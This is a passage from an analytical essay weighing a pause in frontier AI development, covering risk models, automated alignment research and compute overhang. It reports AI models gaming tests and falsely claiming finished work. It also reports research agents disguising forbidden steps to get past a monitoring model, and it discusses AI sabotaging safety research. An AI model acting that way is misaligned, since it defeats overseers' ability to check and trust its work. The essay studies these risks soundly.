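AI could raise this risk before lowering it. Critch and Krueger argue that AI can threaten human existence without reaching human level. If models already on the market help terrorists make pathogens, pausing the development of new models would leave that danger in place and delay any better defences the new ones might bring. But the new models could also help terrorists more than they help the people trying to stop them, and a pause would then prevent something worse. A high background risk is therefore an argument for speed only if the next systems are likely to protect people more than they endanger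 them.

A high risk that lasted forever would also make the vast future in Bostrom's 2003 calculation unlikely. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 percent a year, humanity would survive for another 1,000 years on average, far too short a time to settle a supercluster. In *Summary*, Harris describes a related argument by the philosopher David Thorstad that the case for reducing the risk of extinction is stronger when that risk is lower. The distant future is an argument for hurrying only if the danger is high now and will be close to zero later.

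### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason to expect the danger to fall. In their simplest model, each level of technology has its own yearly risk of catastrophe, and a growing civilisation passes through every level once. The total risk at a level is its yearly risk multiplied by the years spent there, so passing through twice as fast halves it. Stopping forever at any level that carries some risk makes catastrophe certain eventually. If a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, they suggest, the yearly risk might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

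Nothing in that model makes higher levels of technology safe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. When people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so they accept dangerous technologies. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend more on safety. Risk rises and then falls, a pattern the authors call an existential risk Kuznets curve.

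Whether it falls fast enough depends on a number called gamma, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people consume more. If gamma is 1, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of another dollar to them by half, and if gamma is 2, by three quarters. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if gamma is greater than 1.

In the simulation, gamma is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the yearly risk of catastrophe is now 0.1 percent and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival from today is about 65 percent. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, freezing all technology at today's level for ten years would lower it by about 0.65 points.

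These effects are small next to the transition risks people worry about. If the ten-year leap itself had more than about a 1.1 percent chance of causing catastrophe, it would do more harm than good. The benefit would be larger if the background risk were much higher than 0.1 percent, but the simulation gives little support for accepting even a 5 percent transition risk to get there ten years sooner.

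The newsletter article *AI acceleration* nevertheless uses the paper to suggest that faster AI may be safer. But the paper's main result assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that it may be safer to support vaccines and discourage tools for engineering pathogens than to speed up or slow down all research. They favour well-targeted measures against risk that do little harm to technological progress in general. A slowdown in frontier AI is targeted, but it could also slow medicine and clean energy if those fields come to depend on AI. This argument depends more on how much a slowdown would delay those fields than on how much it would delay AI.

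Aschenbrenner built an earlier version of the model alone, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. In the online discussion of that paper, one reader quotes Carl Shulman's complaint that it treats policy on existential risk as a single decision by the whole world to maximise its welfare. In practice, a country can gain from a dangerous technology while others bear part of the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse the effect of wealth on safety.

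According to the same *Summary*, Thorstad objected that consumption drives the risk in the earlier model, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. In the 2024 model, technology raises the risk directly. But that model still rests on the assumption that a society can reduce the danger by holding its consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. That may be true of pandemics, since money buys vaccines and better ventilation. It's less clear for superintelligence, because the obstacle may be that nobody knows how to align it.

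### When the danger lies in the step

Faster progress clearly reduces the danger of living with a technology, but it may not reduce the danger of developing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare the danger of development to Russian roulette, following earlier work by the economist Charles Jones. Someone who will pull the trigger three times faces the same risk whether he does it in a minute or over a year. If developing superintelligence is one such pull, doing it sooner doesn't make it safer, though it does shorten the wait beforehand.

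The speed of an advance affects how risky the advance itself is if experiments interact. Several laboratories training powerful systems at once might create more danger together than they would one after another. Alternatively, one set of precautions might cover them all, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every biology laboratory at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed can therefore raise or lower the total risk.

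The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the same authors explaining that the safest rate stays above zero as long as existing technologies carry any risk. This is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but it has little bearing on a ten-year halt to frontier AI, during which other technologies could keep growing.

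Aschenbrenner's slogan was that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". A reply in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that this no longer holds if the peak of the risk curve is high enough. The reply is wrong if humanity has to cross the peak anyway and its height is fixed, because a higher peak makes it more important to cross quickly. The reply is right if people can stop before the peak or use a delay to lower it, which are the two things supporters of a pause want to do.

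### Wealth as a reason to take the risk

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his model, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how many years to run it. His choice depends heavily on gamma, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer.

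A simplified version shows why. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, that each year of running it brings a 1 percent chance of extinction, and that a year of life is initially worth five years of consumption, roughly the American figure for 2019 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. The planner cares about the standard of living that people keep once AI stops. One more year of AI then gains 10 percent of a year's consumption, against an expected loss of 5 percent, so it is worth the risk. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the expected loss equals the gain, and running AI for longer is no longer worth the risk.

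| Gamma | Years to run AI | Total chance of extinction | Consumption at the end, compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39% | 148 times |
| 2 | 6.1 | 5.9% | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.2% | 1.4 times |

If gamma is 1, each doubling of wealth is worth as much as the last, so the planner keeps accepting the risk of extinction for half a century. If gamma is 2, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a fifth better, and no planner would accept more than a 17 percent chance of extinction to get it. If AI also doubled the years people have left, the highest acceptable risk would rise to 58 percent. Bostrom reports that Jones finds the same pattern in the full model, where lower death rates greatly increase the total risk worth accepting. At ordinary values of gamma, cures are therefore a much stronger reason than wealth to accept danger from AI.

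In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a high gamma means that people want more safety as they get richer, which helps the argument that growth leads out of danger. In Jones's model, it also means that further wealth is worth little to people who are already rich, which weakens the argument for risking extinction to get it. Critics of a slowdown therefore can't treat a high gamma as a general argument for speed.

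*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause. An error in the original code made it return answers that were better than similar ones but not the best available. The corrected code, from August 2025, shows that some pausing is best in some of the cases.

### Whether time alone brings safety

All these arguments change if safety improves with time rather than with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policies and tools make every technology safer each year, no matter how fast technology advances, while each new technology is more dangerous than the last. If technology advances slowly, with the square root of time, humanity in one version of the example has a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If it advances with time to the power of 1.5, that chance is zero. The yearly risk still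 falls at that pace, but so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain.

Treaties, trained inspectors and laboratories' safety habits plausibly take time to develop. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that a few years in which protective technologies advance ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. But this benefit depends on how the time is used, and a year of delay in which nobody does any safety work only adds another year of background risk.

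*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single laboratory that faces two dangers, one from operating existing AI models and the other from training stronger ones. A pause stops the second danger while it lasts, but the first continues. If the laboratory uses all its computers to serve customers during the pause, it does no safety research and gains no protection from the delay, whereas safety research would protect every later model. In Gan's scenario, developing at full speed brings a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Putting safety research first and then catching up on development, using computing power that has grown in the meantime, cuts this to 8 percent even if safety research is much less productive than the scenario assumes.

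Those figures come from fitting the model to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. At the fitted rate, a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety could halve the danger every 2.9 months. Under Binder's rule, if the 20 percent transition risk in the earlier example halved that quickly, someone who counts only the risk of extinction would wait about 27 months, and someone who uses Bostrom's death rate would wait about 13. If the risk halved every ten years, as in the earlier example, their waits would differ by 38 years.

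## Whether more capable AI makes safety work easier

How long it is worth delaying AI development depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the danger, which may depend on how capable AI already is. Opponents of a slowdown often make three claims about this, and someone can accept any one of them while rejecting the other two. The first is that researchers need capable systems to study, because they can't find faults in a system that doesn't exist yet. The second is that releasing weaker systems early teaches developers and society how to handle stronger ones. The third is that capable AI can do much of the safety research itself.

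### Capable systems to study

Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) why a company worried about AI would build it. It expected many of the most serious safety problems to appear only in systems near human level, and thought researchers would struggle to make progress without such systems. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. In one called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, which requires models that can argue. Anthropic also thought that if large models turned out to be dangerous, only experiments on large models could produce convincing evidence of it.

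The argument that safety researchers need more capable models to study was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because today's models already have plenty of faults to study. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the companies' own figures for two of them. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished 29 percent of the time. Researchers could still study both models if training stopped, and they don't need a stronger one to find out why this happens.

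Defenders of the claim can reply that the worst faults haven't appeared yet. A model that can't plan for a month can't carry out a month-long deception, so nobody can practise catching one. That is probably true, but it also means researchers can study the most dangerous faults only by building systems close to the point where those faults become uncontrollable. This is a reason to approach that point in small steps, with time to study the system after each one.

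### Learning from early releases

OpenAI argued for early release, which it calls iterative deployment, in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). It argued that a gradual transition gives people, governments and institutions time to see what AI can do, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. Developers also learn from early release, because millions of users find faults that a small team of testers misses. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything.

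Learning from released systems works when a fault is visible, does limited harm and leaves the developer able to fix it. A flattering chatbot meets all three conditions, but a system that hid its goals until it was powerful enough to resist correction would meet none. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, point out that most sciences correct their mistakes by trying things and seeing what fails. But a developer who wrongly judges a dangerous AI safe may release it before anyone notices the error. OpenAI allowed for this in 2023, saying that the balance of benefits and harms might shift, in which case it would significantly change its release plans.

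The argument for early release also depends on each step being small, which doesn't require releasing models quickly. If a developer releases a much better model every four months and a legislature takes two years to pass a law, six models come out in the meantime. At half that pace, only three do. During a halt to training, people would keep learning from existing models. The argument is much stronger against developing AI in secret and releasing it all at once than against slowing down. OpenAI's essay added that an early start leaves less spare computing power for a sudden jump.

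### Handing the research to AI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI set a four-year goal and promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

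The team ended too early to show whether AI can do safety research, but its end suggests that a company with capable AI may prefer to use its computers for something else.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defended the idea in a 2025 series of essays, calling it "AI for AI safety". He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps build even more capable AI. In the safety loop, AI that people can trust helps them make the next system safe. He most fears that the capability loop will speed up while safety work still depends on a small number of people, who work slowly.

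*Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, by Carlsmith, sets an intermediate goal of building AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that this can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do the research too. If people could solve the whole problem unaided, they could also reach this goal and get help with the rest, and if they couldn't, it might be their only way forward. He also expects any AI that could escape human control to be able to do alignment research, because it would eventually have to align its own successors. If so, someone would probably have a system capable of the work before anyone lost control.

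An AI capable of safety research may not do it honestly or well, and Carlsmith lists many ways it could fail. An AI with goals of its own might sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. People might be unable to tell good research from bad. Alignment is a young field, with few examples and few experts for an AI to learn from. Even if the AI researcher is trustworthy, a company might not give it enough time or computing power. Carlsmith admits he has no clever answer to this last problem beyond putting in the work and making the time.

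Carlsmith therefore doesn't treat automated research as a substitute for slowing down. In a later essay, *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety*, he says that even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work, it still matters how much time they have.

### What AI researchers can do so far

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have begun to test the idea. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that, with little human help, reduces failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. This resembles the problem people would face in supervising a superintelligence, and the researchers reported that the agents outperformed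 humans at it. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks whether AI can help alignment research as much as it already helps AI development.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain small open models against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and tried again, and it could build on the other agents' results.

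Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests of the same failure. For each test, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. Because that mean multiplies the shares, a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also banned distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the agents couldn't copy Claude's good behaviour into the small models.

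The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, so researchers can learn at least some things about larger models from smaller ones.

Twenty-eight human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers got one attempt each and saw no results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of them lucky. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic's summary compares the agents' 85 percent on deception with 20 percent for people,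 but the human figure is the average of six proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. For problems of this kind, a laboratory could buy far more safety research than it can now.

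Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model can align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already had some training in good behaviour, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit used to score the model. The result also covers only the ten failures, not alignment as a whole.

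The study has a bolder title on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits the other version's words "well-characterized". Those words matter because the agents succeeded on problems that already had good tests. When they had only one test to improve, their gains didn't generalise. A failure that is rare, new or visible only after days of independent work may have no test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive further heavy training on other tasks.

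Agents do much worse when they have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

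They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from ideas similar to the authors' own. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their budget for running costs. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the work wasn't good enough, they added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Kirgis and colleagues tried on one of the questions, failed in much the same ways.

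Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the contrast with the study by Chen and colleagues is informative because both used the same model. In mid-2026, AI could search for a better answer once people had decided how to measure one, but it was poor at deciding what to measure and when to start again.

### Checking the work

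Safety research by AI is useful only if people can tell whether it is right. In the study by Chen and colleagues, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' work and reasoning and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents reran an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In others, they built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. The study reported no methods from these attempts.

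Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's written reasoning still tends to reveal when it plans to cheat. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Bowkis and colleagues think that automated research could fail even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Nobody can safely give a superintelligence the chance to do catastrophic harm and watch what it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. People may be systematically bad at that judgement. If developers train an AI to produce research that human reviewers approve of, it learns to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are the ones they miss.

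An AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

They worry most about how to combine evidence from several tests. Suppose that five tests each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03 percent. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that all five rest on the same false assumption, which would make them all miss the system. The chance that all five miss it rises to about 10 percent, more than 300 times higher, although each test looks almost as good as before. AI systems working as researchers are especially likely to share assumptions if they share the same training. The plan also needs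 a new assessment for each generation of AI. If each assessment had a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous successor, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations would be about 40 percent.

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. AI could do much of this work, including developing better ways to check the rest. For instance, researchers could plant errors in a set of studies and measure how many a checking method catches. He expects more trouble with conceptual questions, where people can do little except think about the answer. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing checking methods solve the problem of shared assumptions. Much of this disagreement is about how far experiments on today's systems can show how a superintelligence would behave.

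### The same AI speeds up capability research

AI that can do safety research can also do capability research, the work of making AI more powerful. Suppose that without AI's help, AGI would arrive in six years, after researchers had done six years' worth of safety work. If AI doubles the speed of capability research and triples the speed of safety research, AGI arrives in three years, with nine years' worth of safety work done. If AI triples the speed of both, AGI arrives in two years, with the original six years' worth of safety work done.

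| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Years until AGI | Years' worth of safety work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 6 | 6 |
| Doubled | Tripled | 3 | 9 |
| Tripled | Tripled | 2 | 6 |
| Tripled | Doubled | 2 | 4 |
| Normal | Tripled | 6 | 18 |

In this example, more capable AI makes AGI safer only if it speeds up safety research by a larger factor than capability research. Someone who counts the lives lost to delay might still welcome equal speedups, since AGI would come four years sooner with the same amount of safety work done. But legislatures and treaty negotiators would have two years to prepare instead of six, and they wouldn't work three times faster just because laboratories did. The last row, where AI helps safety researchers while something holds capability research to its normal pace, is by far the best for safety. The usefulness of AI for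 safety is therefore a reason to slow capability research once the AI is good enough to help.

AI may help capability research more than safety research, because developers can usually measure whether a model has become more capable, and AI is good at improving measurable scores. Chen and colleagues themselves fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on alignment is harder to get.

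Human checking makes the difference larger. Suppose checking takes up 5 percent of the time in capability research and 20 percent in safety research, and AI does everything else ten times faster. Capability research then becomes 6.9 times faster and safety research only 3.6 times. AGI arrives in about ten months, with three years' worth of safety work done instead of six.

Carlsmith replies that capability researchers also have trouble judging AI's work, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. He adds that the solution might come too late, after AI has begun to improve itself quickly. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier development depends on the open-ended research that their agents did badly. If much of it does, capability research won't speed up as much as the companies hope. If raising scores is enough, AI could greatly speed up capability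 research while people still have to answer the hardest safety questions themselves.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 show AI quickly taking over parts of the work. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, according to Anthropic. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both of these shares are based on ratings by Claude models, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

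Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. The two findings are compatible, because even if Claude finished its 26 percent of the work instantly, the whole would go only about 35 percent faster unless Claude also sped up the 74 percent that people led. By November, METR's estimate was close to a doubling. None of these figures separates safety work from capability work, so they don't show whether AI is helping one more than the other.

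### Hurrying to AGI, then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues for moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before full deployment. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what AGI will be like. Once it exists, they can examine it directly, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research.

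He expects this to bring very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. After that, researchers will have solved the easier problems, and progress will return to roughly its old pace for several years before becoming very slow. A pause is therefore most useful just after AGI arrives, and each further year achieves less.

In an example with invented rates, AGI arrives with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. During a pause, the risk falls at a rate of 90 percent a year for the first three months, 50 percent a year for the next year, and 10 percent a year after that. A 15-month pause brings the risk down to 5.6 percent, a reduction that would take twelve years at a steady 10 percent a year. About 78 million people would die during the pause at today's death rate, but lowering the risk by 14 percentage points would, on average, save more than a billion of the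 people now alive.

Under the launch rule for people alive today, the pause should end after those 15 months, because another year would lower the risk by only about half a percentage point. Someone who considers only the risk of extinction, and puts that risk from other causes at 0.1 percent a year, would keep waiting through the years of ordinary progress.

Bostrom also finds that in many scenarios it is worth speeding up the work before AGI, to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner. In one case, where AGI would normally take five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away. But hurrying gives up some safety work, and how much that matters depends on whether the pause happens. Suppose that the 20 percent risk in the example is what remains after six years of research, during which it falls by 10 percent a year. If developers reach AGI in three years instead, they start with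 a higher risk:

| | Risk at launch after a 15-month pause | Risk at launch without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in six years | 5.6% | 20% |
| AGI in three years | 7.7% | 27.4% |

Hurrying adds about two percentage points of risk if the pause still happens. Three years of deaths at today's rate come to 2.3 percent of the population, so if AI would prevent all those deaths, the benefit to people alive today roughly equals the added risk. Hurrying without the pause, which follows only the first half of Bostrom's advice, is clearly a mistake because it adds more than seven points and carries the highest risk in the table.

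The advice works only if the developer is able and willing to stop at the right moment. That moment may be hard to recognise, because capabilities may improve gradually and people disagree about exactly what counts as AGI. The developer must then keep the system secure, because researchers would still use it heavily during a pause before deployment. A misaligned AI could do harm inside the laboratory even before deployment, and the researchers would be asking it to help find its own faults. They would also have to avoid using it for capability research, or the system they were testing for safety would soon be out of date.

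The developer also needs time. Carlsmith calls using a head start for safety work "burning a lead", and a company can do this only for as many months as it is ahead. In the example, a four-month lead would bring a 20 percent risk down to about 11 percent. To reduce the risk further, the company would have to fall behind or get rivals to stop too, and competition may rule out both. Bostrom thinks competition makes the date of AGI hard to change, while company leaders or governments might choose the length of the pause more deliberately. But the pressure to release could be greater by then, since a working AGI would be worth far more than the prospect of building one.

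Finally, the developer has to act on what it learns. In one version of Bostrom's model, researchers run a safety test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk, so a system with a 99 percent risk nearly always fails, while one with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five. Such tests help catch very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Bostrom stresses that their value depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A company that has spent years hurrying to build AGI would have to keep its system off the market after a failed test, and perhaps even after a passed one.

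## How a pause could do harm while it lasts and when it ends

Bostrom advises hurrying towards AGI and then pausing, but warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than good. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire. Most are about what people would do during the pause. The best known of the 14 is probably overhang, a sudden jump in AI capabilities that unused computing power and better algorithms could allow when the pause ended.

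### The jump at the end

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises a 2023 debate on the subject, gives the objection that a pause replaces gradual progress with sudden progress, and that gradual progress seems safer.

The argument holds only if chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, developers can use the improvements almost immediately when it ends, and a sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years.

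The size of the jump depends on how fast computing power and software improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Better algorithms and data let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Multiplying training compute by this gain in efficiency gives "effective compute", which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains in its newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

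Suppose training compute would grow fivefold a year without a pause and algorithms improve threefold a year. Effective compute would then grow 15-fold in one year and 225-fold in two. If governments stopped all frontier training for two years, the first model trained afterwards could have up to 225 times the effective compute of the last one trained before the pause. Without a pause, developers would have reached that level by the same date through a series of models instead of in one step.

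If companies buy fewer chips because they can't train larger models, computing power might grow only twofold a year, and the jump when the pause ends would be 36-fold. The jump would also be smaller under a looser rule that limits the size of training runs but allows new models, because developers could use better algorithms as they found them. It would then be 25-fold if computing power grew at the original rate, or fourfold at the lower one.

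To see the harm a jump would do, suppose that a dangerous system needs 1,000 times today's effective compute (an invented figure) and that normal growth resumes after the jump.

| | Jump when the pause ends | Months until a dangerous system | Months with better models than today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | None | 31 | 31 |
| Two-year pause, full catch-up | 225-fold | 31 | 7 |
| Two-year pause, partial catch-up | 36-fold | 39 | 15 |
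| Two-year pause, no catch-up | None | 55 | 31 |

With full catch-up, the pause doesn't delay the dangerous system, and researchers lose 24 of the 31 months they would have had with better models. With partial catch-up, the dangerous system arrives eight months later, but researchers lose 16 months with better models. In return, they get two years with today's models. Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how much safety researchers can learn from today's models and how much they need stronger ones.

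A pause gains the most time if dangerous systems would otherwise have arrived early in it. But a large jump when the pause ends could take developers straight past the danger level. If a dangerous system needed only 100 times today's effective compute, the two-year pause would delay it by less than four months, and if developers then caught up fully, their first new model could be well beyond that level.

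In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability. When progress is gradual, developers can use a well-tested model to help check one that is only slightly stronger. After a jump, the new model may be far more capable than any model they trust. Zach Stein-Perlman is more favourable to slowing AI, but in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) he agrees that time matters most just before AI becomes very dangerous, when researchers can see more clearly what they are dealing with.

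### How much would build up

The fivefold growth in the example is realistic. Training compute for frontier language models has grown at that rate since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. But companies achieved this partly by using more chips for each run and training for longer. The world's AI computing capacity grows more slowly, by 2.6 times a year according to the latest figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the two-year jump is about 61-fold.

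Estimates of software progress differ much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. The newsletter article from Epoch AI includes all stages of training and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the combined two-year jump would be 27-fold at the low end of that range and almost 17,000-fold at the high end.

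Some software gains would not build up during a pause, because they depend on the size of the training run. The article cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in small runs, but 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. These gains would stop growing while runs stayed the same size, then grow again as runs got larger after the pause.

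How quickly developers could use the gains depends on whether they had kept building data centres. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the wait. If companies stopped building during the pause, they couldn't make a large jump as soon as it ended. But if only training were paused, they could keep selling access to existing models, and demand for that could keep them building. They could later use many of the same chips for training.

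*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, argues that a pause would reduce investment in chips, research and supporting software, and that fewer people would enter the field. One commenter replied that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, would keep improving them anyway. He assumed 64-fold progress in chips over three years, another 64-fold in algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending, for a total jump of about 32,000-fold. His figure for chips now looks far too high. At the 49 percent yearly improvement in performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports, chips would improve about 3.3-fold in three years, and the total jump would be about 1,700-fold. That is still very large, but most of it comes from his assumptions about algorithms and spending.

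Existing models could also become more useful during a pause. As Belrose points out, cheaper computing lets a model write many possible answers, compare them and check its own work. So even a perfectly enforced halt to training would not keep AI's abilities at today's level.

### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs are common, there should be cases in which an outside event stopped a technology while its main components kept improving, and the technology then quickly caught up. In December 2023, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reported finding no good example of this in several hundred graphs of technological progress.

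The land speed record came closest to catching up after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to the war, and did not properly resume until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines developed for aircraft, and jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly for two years, though not quite to its earlier trend. Few people were trying to break the record, and someone might have put a jet engine in a car much sooner if there had been serious money in it.

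This is some evidence against a full catch-up, but it isn't strong, because very few technologies have been completely halted and then completely freed to resume, so an overhang had few chances to appear. The catch-up could be smaller for AI than for fast cars because AI companies buy a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a pause could slow progress in chips, whereas racing cars had no effect on the market for jet engines. It could also be larger, because AI is valuable enough that companies would rush to use any gains that had built up. AI Impacts still considers an overhang plausible, but expects progress after a pause to resume at the old rate or more slowly.

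Stein-Perlman thinks progress after a pause would fall somewhere between catching up fully and resuming at the old rate, but he doesn't know where. Developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one, so a company that skipped several sizes would probably do the largest run badly. A pause would also interrupt the use of AI to improve AI. But a limit on computing power might push researchers to look for much more efficient methods. One reader of his essay argued that companies neglect such methods because buying more chips is easier. If some of those methods also worked well in large runs, the limit could lead to a bigger jump when it ended.

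Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chips as well as training. Belrose thinks this is politically much harder, because the same kinds of chips also run video games and scientific software. Governments could also end the pause gradually, but she objects that progress would still be faster than normal. In the original example, if developers closed the 225-fold gap over two years, on top of their usual progress, effective compute would grow 225-fold a year instead of 15-fold. If they closed it over six years, effective compute would grow 37-fold a year. Governments could avoid any speed-up only by keeping developers permanently two years behind what their chips and algorithms allowed.

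### Leaks and controls

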